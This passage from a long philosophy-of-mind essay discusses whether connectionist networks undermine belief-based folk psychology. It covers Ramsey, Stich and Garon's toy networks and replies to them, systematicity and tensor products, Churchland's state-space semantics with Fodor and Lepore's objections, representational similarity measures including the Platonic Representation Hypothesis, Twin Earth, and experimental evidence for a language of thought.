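The first set alone turns (1, 1) into (4, 2) and (1, −1) into (0, 0). The second alone turns (1, −1) into (2, −4) and (1, 1) into (0, 0). Subtracting the second set erases the second memory. This changes every weight, but the network still turns (1, 1) into (4, 2). A network can therefore lose one memory and keep the other, as Henry lost a single belief, even if both memories are stored in the same weights.

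It is less clear whether the two memories can act separately. When the input is (1, 1), the second set contributes nothing to the output, so only the first memory seems active. But the same four weights are also the sum of (3, 0; −1, 0) and (0, 1; 0, 3). On this division, one memory pairs (1, 0) with (3, −1), the other pairs (0, 1) with (1, 3), and the input (1, 1) activates both. Nothing in the weights favours one division over the other. Looking up which pairs the network learned from wouldn't settle the question, because that is a fact about its past, and Alice's case requires a fact about what is moving her now.

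Larger networks make the problem worse. If two inputs are similar, as the codes for dogs with fur and dogs with paws are, learning the response to one can disturb the response to the other. The output of a hidden unit is also usually not proportional to its total input, so the contributions of different memories no longer simply add up.

### What follows if memory works like this

Ramsey and colleagues call their networks "tiny toys" and do not claim that human memory works the same way. They conclude only that if the best models of human memory are networks in which information is widely distributed and the hidden units have no natural interpretation as symbols, propositional attitudes do not exist. They add that the models must be rivals to psychological theories of memory, not just descriptions of the hardware. A brain could run a semantic network on distributed hardware, just as a computer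 can store a sentence in scattered parts of its memory.

Ramsey and colleagues admit that nobody has a general rule for telling when a new theory shows that an old theory's posits don't exist, as with phlogiston, and when it only describes them better, as Copernicus described the planets better than Ptolemy. Someone has to judge how different the old and new posits are. They think the difference here is very great because nothing in Network A can do what beliefs do in the Alice and Clouseau examples, where one belief is active while another is idle.

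They also argue that people treat everyone who believes that dogs have fur as a psychological kind, a group with something psychologically important in common. Networks A and B both store that fact, as would any number of networks trained on slightly different lists. But described by their weights, these networks look like "a chaotically disjunctive set", with nothing in common that could figure in a law.

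Someone who finds it obvious that people have beliefs can accept the conditional and reject the networks. Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to do this. Critics who wanted to keep both the networks and beliefs had to find beliefs in the networks or show that beliefs don't have to be so separate.

### Clark looks at the hidden units

The philosopher Andy Clark replied in *Connectionist Minds* that networks with very different weights can still be alike at a higher level of description. A researcher can present each input, record the activity of the hidden units and sort the activation vectors into clusters. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg did this for NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. The vectors for vowels and consonants fell into separate groups, and versions trained from different random weights had similar clusters. So two networks may group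 inputs in a similar way even if none of their weights match.

This is a good answer to the argument about kinds, but activity patterns don't last the way beliefs do. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas a network has a given pattern only while it is processing the relevant input, and it has only one pattern at a time. One could instead identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, but Ramsey and colleagues reply that such dispositions are not separately active. When the network responds to p, there seems to be no sense in which its disposition to respond to q was active or inactive.

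But perhaps the same thing doesn't have to be both the standing belief and the active one. Chalmers suggests that the weights could hold the standing belief, and a pattern of activity could be that belief when it is active. Egan sees no reason to demand a uniform account. Fodor's theory doesn't provide one, since nobody has room to store a sentence for everything they believe, and defenders of inner sentences treat many standing beliefs as dispositions.

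Network A also can't show whether this proposal works, because it answers each proposition in a single pass and never infers one from another. A network that reasoned in steps might pass through the pattern for "The train no longer runs" on its way to "The butler is lying". If it did so without passing through the pattern for "The hotel is closed", that would be at least some evidence that it relied on the belief about the train. The toy networks show that a network can store facts without storing each one as a separate item, but Clouseau's case is about inference.

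Clark also proposed testing whether a belief caused an action by asking whether the person would have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have dialled if she had not believed that there had been a crash, but she still would have if she had not believed that cats have fur. So the first belief was a cause and the second was not. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), answers that the test fails in the cases that matter. Suppose Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then imply that the train belief was not a cause, even though it was the one he used.

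Stich is right that the test fails for Clouseau. But any attempt to define causes by what would have happened otherwise runs into the same familiar problem. For example, if two people throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, the second would have broken it anyway. We can still tell which stone was the cause by tracing the path of each. Clark needs something comparable to trace inside the network, and the patterns in a step-by-step inference might provide it.

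### Smolensky draws a boundary

In *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology*, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky analysed the kind of network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had used. He argued that having a belief corresponds to satisfying a geometrical condition, which networks with quite different weights can do.

A network with two inputs and one output illustrates the idea. It answers "true" if the weighted sum of its inputs is more than 1. If the code for p is (1, 1), the network answers "true" to p whenever

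w₁ + w₂ > 1.

We can plot each network as a point, using its two weights as coordinates. The networks that store p all lie on one side of a straight line. Now let the code for q be (1, 0), so that a network stores q whenever w₁ > 1. The network with weights (3, −1) stores both propositions, while the one with weights (0, 2) stores only p. These networks share neither weight, but both are on the p side of the line, and a network that moved from the first point to the second would lose the belief that q and keep the belief that p. With hidden units, the boundary between networks that store a proposition and those that don't is usually curved, but the idea is the same.

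The networks that store p are therefore not a chaotic set. The boundary also allows beliefs to come and go separately, at least in favourable cases. The boundary is a weaker answer to Alice's case, because w₁ + w₂ > 1 is just the condition for answering "true" to p, written in terms of the weights. A network that stores p meets this condition all the time, whether or not p has anything to do with what the network is currently doing.

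Stich and the philosopher Ted Warfield answered both Clark and Smolensky in *Do Connectionist Minds Have Beliefs?* Using the original argument, they can grant that networks share clusters or fall on the same side of a boundary, and still ask what would make it true that Clouseau used one belief and not the other. Clusters describe how the network groups its inputs, and a boundary describes which answers it would give. Neither is by itself a state that can take part in one inference and not in another. Granting the similarities leaves the argument about kinds considerably weaker than it was in 1990, so their case depends mostly on the requirement that beliefs can be active separately.

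### Separate without a separate place

Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel responded to that challenge with their own network. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network that lets one add or delete a single representation. Forster and Saidel argued that its representations also act separately. In his dissertation, *Folk Psychology, Learning, and Connectionism* (1993), Saidel had already defended a connectionist model of the mind while accepting that beliefs and desires explain behaviour.

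One can object that the parts of such a network that act separately are not distributed, so the network does not show that superposed memories can be separate causes. This is a real difficulty for Forster and Saidel, because the more cleanly the memories can be separated, the less the network resembles Network A. But separate deletion, at least, doesn't require separate parts. In the four-weight example, erasing one memory changes every weight and leaves the other memory intact. Ramsey and colleagues can hardly say that this is the wrong kind of separateness, since they concede that a word processor's sentences would be functionally discrete even if each were scattered across the computer's memory, because one could erase any of them without changing the rest. They also concede that the discovery of a hidden code of this sort in their networks would seriously undermine their argument.

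Egan attacks the argument at an earlier step. Ramsey, Stich and Garon observe that no identifiable part of the network represents a particular proposition, and infer that the representation of that proposition plays no causal role. This follows only if a cause must be a discrete part, and they do not argue for that. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists count the gene as a distinct cause of the disease, even though she thinks the chemical structure that realises it is unlikely to have any special significance in biochemistry.

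The example is unfortunate, because biochemists had long known the structure responsible, a change of one base in a gene for haemoglobin. A radio is a better example of her point. The current in an aerial is the sum of the signals from all the stations in range, and no electron belongs to one station. Yet one station's signal makes the loudspeaker play the news, and the others have no effect. The division into stations is not arbitrary, because the tuner responds to only one frequency.

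The radio example also suggests a way to tell which memory is active in the four-weight network. The weights allow many divisions, but a later part of the system might respond to some components of the output and ignore others. If it did, we would have some reason to treat the division that matched those responses as the real one. Whether brains contain anything like tuners for individual beliefs is an empirical question that Egan's argument doesn't answer, but the argument does show that superposition alone can't rule out separate causes.

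Egan also denies that folk psychologists have any view about how beliefs work inside the head. Children can ascribe beliefs competently by about six, and there is no evidence that they have learned a theory of cognitive architecture. Adults agree about what people believe while knowing almost nothing about how beliefs produce their effects. On her "minimalist" account, to ascribe a belief is only to claim that someone has an internal state with a certain content and certain typical causes and effects. Unlike behaviourism, this account requires an internal state, so a robot whose limbs were moved by Martian scientists by remote control would have no beliefs of its own, however human its behaviour.

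This makes folk psychology very hard to refute, but perhaps not as hard as Egan suggests. She accepts that people are committed to something like propositional modularity. A six-year-old with no opinion about neurons may still assume that there is a fact about which of two reasons his mother acted on. If nothing inside people ever made claims about their reasons true, his assumption would be false.

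Clark went further and denied that folk psychology requires beliefs to be causes in any straightforward sense. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) complains that philosophers, himself included, had been deciding what ordinary people think without studying them. He notes that when psychologists studied people's intuitive ideas about physics, they found quite surprising ones, and that people's ideas about belief may be surprising too.

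### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn considered distributed networks a bad theory of thought. Their best-known argument starts from systematicity, the observation that anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann.

People who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann. We should expect this if thoughts are built from reusable parts, as sentences are, because the second thought only rearranges the parts of the first. But someone could train a network to represent that Ann loves Bob without enabling it to represent that Bob loves Ann, so saying that the mind is a network would not explain why human thought is systematic. Someone could also design a network to operate on sentence-like symbols, but it would then only implement the theory that Fodor and Pylyshyn already held.

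Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, object that this assumes connectionists do without structured representations, when many of them had tried to build some. Smolensky's own method, the tensor product, combines a vector for each person with a vector for the role that person plays. Let Ann be (1, 2) and Bob (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved be (1, −1). Multiplying each number for the person by each number for the role gives

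Ann as lover: (1, 1; 2, 2)
Bob as loved: (3, −3; 1, −1)
Ann loves Bob: (4, −2; 3, 1).

To find out who the lover is, we multiply each row of the last pattern by (1, 1) and add. This gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4, or (2, 4), which is twice the vector for Ann. Building the pattern for "Bob loves Ann" by the same method gives (4, 2; 3, −1), so a network that can build one of these patterns has what it needs to build the other.

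Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied that Ann's vector is not present when the network has the pattern (4, −2; 3, 1). In a written sentence, the word "Ann" is on the page whenever the whole sentence is, so it can affect what happens next. The parts of Smolensky's pattern can only be recovered by calculation, and Fodor and McLaughlin doubted that such parts could be causes. This dispute is very close to the one over Alice, and the radio is relevant here too. A later stage of the network could perform the multiplication and respond to whoever turned out to be the lover. If it did, it is hard to see why the part would not count as making a difference.

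Even so, Smolensky shows only that a network can be systematic, not why human thought has to be. Sentence-like symbols don't guarantee systematic thought either, because a programmer could use a single unstructured symbol for each whole thought. Clark suggested that people might acquire systematic thought partly by learning a systematic language, though he admitted that "a 'might' is not a proof". He also pointed out that symbol-based theories had their own serious gap, since Fodor himself despaired of explaining how people use any relevant part of what they know to answer a new question. Networks are good at weighing many considerations at once.

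The argument therefore fails to rule out networks, but it is still fair to ask for an explanation. How much there is to explain depends on how systematic people and animals are, which is a question for experiments.

### How separate is separate enough?

On a strict reading of functional discreteness, each belief must be a distinct part of the system that a scientist could identify without first asking how it affects behaviour. On a lenient reading, the system can store beliefs in any way, as long as each one can be gained or lost, and can have effects, separately from the others. The strict reading makes folk psychology much easier to refute, because evidence that human memory is distributed and superposed would be enough, without any study of how people use what they remember.

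The lenient reading has more support. Ramsey and colleagues themselves accept scattered sentences in a word processor, and Alice's case doesn't depend on where her reasons are. Scientists can still test this reading by finding out both whether removing one belief leaves unrelated beliefs unchanged and whether some later process responds to one belief when another would have had the same effect. Researchers who edit individual facts in language models try something like the first test, but a system could pass that test and fail the second.

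If people failed the second test, there would be no fact about whether Alice went to her office for the e-mails or for the research assistant. That would be surprising, and many ordinary explanations would be too specific to be true. But it would not follow that Alice wanted neither. Her two desires could together explain why she went, as the weight of the whole bag explained the broken shelf.

Even on the strict reading, getting from "people are wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs" takes a further step, which Stich came to think has no clear justification. The philosopher William Lycan held that "belief" refers to some inner state that carries information, and that people may be wrong about most of its properties. In 1990 Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought this too generous, because by the same reasoning phlogiston might exist and be oxygen. A year later Stich suspected that ordinary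 ideas about reference don't settle what a word refers to when the theory behind it is badly wrong. If so, "There are no beliefs" may be neither true nor false, and it would be more useful to ask which of people's assumptions about beliefs are correct.

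## If inner states are not sentence-like, what do they represent?

The toy networks of Ramsey and colleagues classified "Dogs have fur" as true without storing anything that looked like that sentence. If brains work similarly, their states must still represent the world somehow, since people are often right about it. From about 1986, Churchland drew mainly on work with artificial neural networks to develop an account of how brain states do this, and he gave the account its latest form in *Plato's Camera* (2012). On this account, a momentary representation is a point in an activation space, and a concept is a region of that space. What a point represents depends on its position relative to other points.

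### A space of tastes

One of Churchland's examples is taste. Suppose the tongue has four kinds of receptor, which respond mainly to sweet, sour, salty and bitter substances, and each kind can be active at any of ten levels, from 0 to 9. A taste is then a list of four numbers, or a point in a four-dimensional space. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Sweet | Sour | Salty | Bitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
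| **Typical peach** | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Typical lemon** | 2 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| **Unfamiliar fruit** | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

We measure the distance between two tastes by squaring the difference on each dimension, adding the squares and taking the square root. The unfamiliar fruit is √(4 + 1 + 1 + 0), or about 2.4, from the peach and about 6.8 from the lemon, so it tastes more like a peach. *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* (Bickle, Mandik and Landreth 2019) adapts a diagram from Churchland in which a surface divides the space into regions. Each region is a concept, and the point at its centre is the concept's prototype. The taste (5, 6, 0, 2) lies exactly halfway between the peach and the lemon, and a person might well hesitate over which of the two it resembles more.

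Four channels with ten levels each can distinguish 10,000 tastes, far more than English has words for. If Ann accepts the sentence "This tastes like a peach", we learn that her taste state is in the peach region, but not where in that region. This is a more definite version of the 1981 idea that an accepted sentence is a projection of a richer state.

Churchland thought that people probably represent faces in a space of at least twenty dimensions. Matthew Brown's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, on the Blog of the APA, describes a network that learns to sort faces into male and female. It comes to place typical male and female faces in two separate regions, with exaggerated faces at the far ends and ambiguous ones near the boundary. Such a network can also give the right answer when part of a picture is missing, which Churchland calls vector completion. Similarly, someone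 with a cold might get signals from only the first three taste channels, (8, 3, 0), and still recognise a peach.

This account covers the content of inner states but not attitudes such as belief and desire. A point near the peach prototype could be involved in tasting a peach, remembering one or wanting one, so something else about the brain must distinguish these cases.

### Points on a road map

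Each dimension of the taste space is easy to interpret because it corresponds to a kind of receptor, but activity deeper in the brain is much harder to interpret. Churchland, in *What Happens to Reliabilism Liberated from Propositional Attitudes?*, points out that activity on the retina represents a scene roughly as a photograph does. After the signal passes through several layers of connections, the activity no longer resembles anything, at least if we look at one pattern at a time.

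He compares such a pattern to a point on a road map. The point stands for a particular junction because of its distances from all the other roads and junctions on the map. Its grid reference, G-17, doesn't determine what it stands for, since the printer could have rotated the whole road system by 45 degrees relative to the grid without making the map wrong. He thinks an activation vector likewise gets its meaning from its place among the prototypes that the network has learned. Philosophers call this semantic holism, the view that the content of each concept depends on the others.

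Churchland contrasts this with the view of Fodor and Fred Dretske that each concept gets its meaning individually, from whatever typically causes it. He objects that such theories can't explain persistent error. If people's regular responses fix what a state means, it is hard to see how those responses could be regularly wrong. On the map account, Ann makes a one-off mistake if something triggers a point that her map assigns to something else. She makes a persistent mistake if the map itself is faulty, like the map of people who saw the setting Sun move downwards past a motionless Earth.

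This account of error is attractive, but it assumes that there is a fact about what the map represents. It also makes it harder to explain how two people could share a concept, a problem Fodor first raised.

### What Nebraska has to do with Guadalajara

Fodor and the philosopher Ernie Lepore challenged Churchland in 1992. If two concepts are similar because they occupy similar positions in the same space, we need to know when two people have the same space. It seems that their spaces must at least have the same dimensions. If each dimension is a neuron, Ann's space and her neighbour's don't meet this condition, because their brains have different numbers of neurons and no neuron in one is the counterpart of a particular neuron in the other. If the dimensions are instead meaningful properties, such as hardness or width of nose, we need to know when two dimensions mean the same thing, which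 is the original problem of comparing meanings between people.

Differences in what people have learned cause more trouble. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, imagine someone who thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and someone else who has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks. If every such difference changes the concept, probably no two people have the same concept of Nebraska, or of anything else. If only some differences count, Churchland needs a rule to tell which. Philosophers used to appeal to a distinction between what is true by definition and what is merely true, but Fodor and Lepore deny that this distinction exists.

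Churchland replied in 1998 by giving up the comparison of dimensions. He now said that a point's content depends on its position relative to the other contentful points and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment. Two networks with different numbers of units could then have the same concepts if the relative distances between their points were the same. He thought a new way of comparing networks had met the challenge.

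### Comparing distances

The new method comes from Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, and has three steps:

1. Present the same stimuli to both networks, and record the activation vector that each stimulus produces in the hidden units.
2. Within each network, calculate the distance between every pair of vectors.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

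A correlation of 1 means the two lists match perfectly apart from scale. A correlation of 0 means they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 means long distances in one list go with short distances in the other.

Suppose network X has two hidden units and represents red as (0, 0), yellow as (3, 0) and blue as (3, 4). Network Y has three hidden units and represents the same colours as (1, 3, 0), (7, 9, 3) and (11, 1, 11). Although the vectors differ, the distances between the colours are in the same proportions in both networks. The table also includes a third network, Z.

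| Pair | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red and yellow** | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| **Yellow and blue** | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| **Red and blue** | 5 | 15 | 3 |

Every distance in Y is three times the corresponding distance in X, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. The correlation between X and Z is −1, because red is closest to yellow in X and closest to blue in Z. We can calculate these correlations without knowing what any unit stands for, and rotating, shifting, reflecting or enlarging a whole space doesn't change them.

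Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. This gives each network 196,251 distances to compare, one for each pair of samples. In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units but received the samples in one of four codes, meant to resemble the sense organs of different species. Three codes gave measurements of light at twelve wavelengths, with each measurement either written as a decimal, written as eight binary digits, or spread over several units. The fourth gave only the sample's number in the list.

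Networks that used the same code but started from different random weights had correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks that used the decimal, binary and spread-out codes were above 0.8. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten hidden units had an average correlation of 0.934 with others that used the same code. So two networks can arrange colours in nearly the same way even if they have different numbers of hidden units.

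The evidence about different "species" is weaker. The decimal and spread-out codes already had a correlation of nearly 1 before any network learned from them, and the binary code had a correlation of about 0.6 with each. The list-number code was almost unrelated to the others, so it is the hardest test. Networks that used it matched the rest less closely in the first experiment, and in the second their correlation with the decimal networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this was most likely because they trained the networks for less time in the second experiment. Even if they are right, the comparison that would tell us most about different senses is still unsettled.

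The low figure also raises a question about what the test measures, because both kinds of network had learned to sort samples under the same five labels. If a low correlation means that their contents differ, the networks have rather different concepts of red even when they pick out the same samples as red. If they have the same concept, the detailed arrangement of points is not essential to it. A low correlation is therefore poor evidence that two networks have different concepts, though a high one may be good evidence that they share them.

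Neuroscientists now use a similar method called representational similarity analysis. Kriegeskorte, Kiani and Bandettini, who cite Laakso and Cottrell as forerunners, used it to compare a visual area in monkeys and humans. But Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that it can mislead researchers about mechanism. If every photograph of a boat in a collection also shows water, one system could group the photographs by the boats and another by the water, and the distances between their representations might still match.

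### Rocks, diamonds and a dying president

Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had not answered their question, which was how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of a neuron, while each dimension of a semantic space is a property that the person takes things to have. In their view, Churchland had shown at most how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states, and he still needed to argue that similar brain states have similar contents.

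To show that the further argument is missing, they describe someone, here called Ann, whose space has dimensions only for hardness, colour and weight. Her neighbour's space has the same three dimensions plus one for being alive, and he thinks that rocks are much more alive than turtles. He places rocks exactly where Ann does on the three shared dimensions, but it would still be odd to say that the two of them have the same concept of a rock.

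That is a fair objection to anyone who matches concepts by their shared dimensions. But Laakso and Cottrell match distances, which the neighbour's opinion changes, so their test does register the disagreement. Suppose that in Ann's space the distance from rock to brick is 3, from brick to turtle 4, and from rock to turtle 5. The neighbour agrees with her about everything else, but on his extra dimension a brick scores 0, a turtle 3 and a rock 12. His distances are then about 12.4, 5 and 10.3, and their correlation with Ann's falls from 1 to about −0.3.

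A correlation between two people's inner states still doesn't distinguish disagreeing about rocks from having a different concept of a rock. Homer knew that water is wet and drinkable but not that it is H<sub>2</sub>O. We couldn't determine from a correlation of, say, 0.7 whether he had our concept of water. Churchland can reply that there is no sharp line, and that people share concepts only to a degree.

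Fodor and Lepore don't think degrees of similarity are enough. Any two things are similar in some respects and different in others, and the differences may matter a great deal. An imitation diamond is very similar to a diamond, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a diamond. The folk law that people do what they believe will get them what they want therefore requires the desire and the belief to be about exactly the same thing.

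This is less damaging than it looks, because the desire and the belief belong to one person. If Ann wants to stay dry and believes that an umbrella will keep her dry, both states can involve the same region of her own space. Her neighbour's concept of being dry may be only similar to hers, but the law still holds for each of them, and we need similarity only when we compare the two people.

Their argument about truth is harder to answer. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but it doesn't make the sentence true. Churchland could say that a concept is a region with a boundary, and that a man in a coma falls just outside the region for the dead. But a boundary in activation space separates activation vectors, not men. To apply it to Nixon, we need to know which things in the world the region stands for.

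Churchland's causal relations are supposed to explain what a state represents. Fodor and Lepore then ask why we need the distances between activation vectors. If a state can mean *red* because red things cause it, another can surely mean *dog* because dogs cause it, and position in a space seems unnecessary to explain either meaning. One could reply that the distances determine which activation vectors count as the same concept, while the causes determine what that concept is about. This division is sensible, but it concedes a good deal to Fodor, because a concept no longer gets its content from its neighbours.

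### Do large models end up with the same map?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve. They claimed that this holds even between models of images and models of text, and suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Researchers can test this by giving pictures to one model and the matching captions to another, then comparing which items each model represents as similar. If the hypothesis is right, Fodor and Lepore's problem may be less serious in practice, since systems with very different histories would end up with similar maps.

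*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Standard measures of overall similarity give even unrelated representations a positive score when the space has many dimensions and the researcher has few samples. This chance score grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of dimensions to samples. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives 144 chances of a lucky match for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

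To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and measure the similarity again. They do this many times, repeating the search for the best layers each time. They then count only the part of an observed score that exceeds what shuffled data usually produce.

After this correction, most of the convergence on overall measures disappeared, but the models' spaces still had similar neighbours for each item. One can measure this by finding, for example, each item's ten nearest neighbours in both spaces and counting how many they share. With 1,001 items, two unrelated spaces would share 10 in 1,000, or 1%, by chance, however many dimensions they have. The models' spaces shared neighbours well beyond chance, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. Similarly, the London Underground diagram shows which stations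 are next to one another but is unreliable about distances.

These problems hardly affect Laakso and Cottrell's result, because they used 627 samples and at most ten hidden units and did not search through layers. But if the pattern in large models is general, it counts against Churchland's 1998 answer, which needs *distances* to match. He could instead require only that neighbourhoods match. That might be enough to place prototypes in roughly corresponding regions, but it would no longer give each point an exact position on a map.

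Researchers disagree about whether overall convergence has disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting for the search over layers can itself remove the growth in similarity, so they consider the question open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the surviving measures differ from the others in what they compare as well as in how local they are. The important difference may therefore be whether a measure compares relations or distances, rather than how local it is.

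*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports the surprising finding that language models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained models were, with average scores of 0.864 and 0.612 on one overall measure. It concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared architecture and the shared statistics of language, and is not evidence of a common model of reality. A high score therefore can't be taken as a sign of learning, but the figures don't show that trained models resemble each other for the same reasons as untrained ones. Trained models could also be similar because their training data describes the same world.

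If two spaces have matching distances, we can translate between them. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes work by Moschella and colleagues on "relative representations", which relies on relations within a space staying the same when the coordinates differ. For example, suppose network X represents orange as (1.5, 0), halfway between red and yellow. Its distances from red, yellow and blue are 1.5, 1.5 and about 4.3. Distances in Y are three times as long, so we look for a point 4.5 from red, 4.5 from yellow and about 12.8 from blue. The only such point is (4, 6, 1.5), so we can translate orange into Y without knowing what any of Y's units do.

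This translation began from three colours that we already knew how to match. Simulations show that a program can sometimes match the concepts of two systems using only the similarities within each, though some outside information helps a great deal. But even a perfect match relates the two systems only to each other. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports overwhelming evidence that representations converge but no consensus about what they converge *to*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the convergence hypothesis contains no adequate criterion for what a representation is about. If foxes at dusk produce the same state as dogs, the state might represent dogs or dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk. A second model that responds the same way would match the first perfectly and would not help us decide between the two.

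### Water on two planets

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and clouds is XYZ, a compound that looks, tastes and behaves like water but is not H<sub>2</sub>O. Everyone on Earth has a duplicate there. Suppose that neither Ann nor her duplicate, Twin Ann, knows any chemistry, and ignore that their bodies contain different liquids. Their brains are then in exactly the same state.

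Ann and Twin Ann both say "There is water in the street." Putnam held that "water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O when Ann says it and to XYZ when Twin Ann does. If someone secretly flooded Ann's street with XYZ, she would say the same sentence and be wrong, like someone who mistakes fool's gold for gold. Putnam wrote about the meanings of words, but other philosophers extended the point to beliefs. The view that the content of a belief depends partly on the believer's surroundings is called externalism.

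The distances between activation vectors are the same in Ann and Twin Ann, so Laakso and Cottrell's test would give a correlation of exactly 1. If externalism is right, they still believe different things. Similarly, if two towns had exactly the same layout, one road map would fit both. We couldn't tell from the map alone which town it showed, so we would have to find out where the mapmaker had been.

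Churchland could accept this, since his 1998 account included causal relations to the environment. Ann's state would then be about H<sub>2</sub>O because that is what she has been drinking and getting wet in. Or he could insist that the twins have the same concept, which applies to any clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain. That is not absurd for people who know no chemistry. But then Ann would be right to call XYZ "water", and chemists who later refused to would be changing the word's meaning instead of correcting her.

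Everyday cases also show that what makes a belief true depends partly on the believer's surroundings. If Ann and a man in another city both think "It is raining here", each belief is true if it is raining on that person's street. One of them can be right and the other wrong, no matter how alike their brains are.

A projection maps each state to only one image. So if "believes that there is water in the street" is true of Ann but false of Twin Ann, who is in the same inner state, the ascription can't be a projection of that state alone. At most, it is a projection of the inner state together with the believer's surroundings and past. The ascription leaves out most of what is going on in Ann's brain and adds something that isn't in her brain.

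Some philosophers conclude that psychologists should ignore this addition and study only the "narrow" content that the twins share. This seems right for predicting movements, since both Anns will reach for their umbrellas and the chemistry of rain makes no difference to how their arms move. But people usually want to predict more than movements. If someone asks Ann for a glass of water, we expect her to come back with water, while Twin Ann, who makes the same movements, will come back with XYZ.

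A neuroscientist who knew everything about Ann's brain but nothing about where she had lived could therefore work out which things she treats as alike and what she will do next, but not which liquid her beliefs are about. The same applies to anyone who studies a system using only a probe or another instrument that reads its internal states.

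## What do experiments on people and animals show?

A belief usually combines several things. Ann's belief that Bob has her umbrella involves Bob, the umbrella and the relation of having, and a point in activation space does not show how the brain combines them. According to the language of thought hypothesis, the brain combines inner representations by rules, much as speakers combine words into sentences. Fodor defended the hypothesis mainly with philosophical arguments, such as the argument from systematicity. In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022) defend it with experiments, mainly on vision, infants, animals and snap judgements, where one would least expect to find anything like a sentence.

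### Six signs of a sentence-like code

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for six properties:

1. Discrete constituents. We can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and leave "pink" untouched. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch of paint shows both the colour and the shape.
2. Role-filler independence. "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann" contain the same Ann and the same role of lover, whoever fills it.
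3. Predicate–argument structure. The representation applies a predicate to a subject, as "Ann is tall" does, and the result is true or false.
4. Logical operators, which are separate symbols for *not*, *and*, *or* and *if*.
5. Inferential promiscuity. The system can use the representation in many different inferences, automatically and without the help of spoken language.
6. Abstract content. A symbol can stand for a bottle without standing for any particular shape or colour of bottle.

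They predict that the six properties cluster, so a system with some of them probably has others. They do not claim that a language of thought must have all six, and they accept that the brain also uses other formats, such as images and maps, which may share some of the properties.

### Keeping track of objects

When a ball rolls behind a sofa, the visual system keeps a temporary record of it, which psychologists call an object file. In one kind of experiment, a picture appears in each of two boxes on a screen. The pictures vanish, the boxes move, and a word appears in one of them. People respond faster to the word "apple" if it appears in the box that held the picture of an apple. The word looks nothing like the picture, so the file seems to record the category and not just the appearance. The effect does not occur when the picture and word are merely associated, as with bread and butter.

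Other experiments test whether object files have separable parts. People who try to remember several coloured bars may forget a bar's colour but remember its orientation, or the reverse. Suppose they forget the colour of 20% of the bars and the orientation of 30%. If the losses are independent, they will forget both for only 6% of the bars. If each file were kept or lost as a whole, they would always forget both together. The results fit independent forgetting much better. People also swap features, such as by remembering one object's colour as another's. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude that an object file has something like a subject, which picks out the object, and predicates, which can become separated from the subject.

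In a commentary published with their article, Ned Block objects that these experiments concern working memory, which briefly holds what someone has seen. He thinks perception itself is more like a picture. For example, when two nearby shapes of different sizes flicker in turn, people see a single shape that moves and grows smoothly. Block may well be right about perception, but his objection does little to weaken the case for sentence-like beliefs. Working memory is closer to thought than early vision is, and Block agrees that in working memory the brain often recodes what it has seen into a less picture-like form.

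Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery raise a more serious problem. If the brain uses many formats, and several of them share the six properties, finding some of the properties is weak evidence for any one format. Suppose the properties of object files would turn up 90% of the time if the brain used sentence-like representations, and 60% of the time if it used something else. Finding them would then multiply the odds in favour of sentence-like representations by only 1.5. Attah and Machery also count at most four of the six properties in any one system that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues discuss, and point out that some neural networks show several of the properties together.

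### Which cup has the sticker?

Logical operators are the hardest of the six to find in creatures without language. In a well-known test, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and shows that one cup is empty. Many animals choose the other cup, and so do two-year-old children. They might be reasoning "It is in A or B, and it is not in A, so it is in B." Or they might have thought only "maybe A" and "maybe B", and dropped the first thought when they saw that A was empty.

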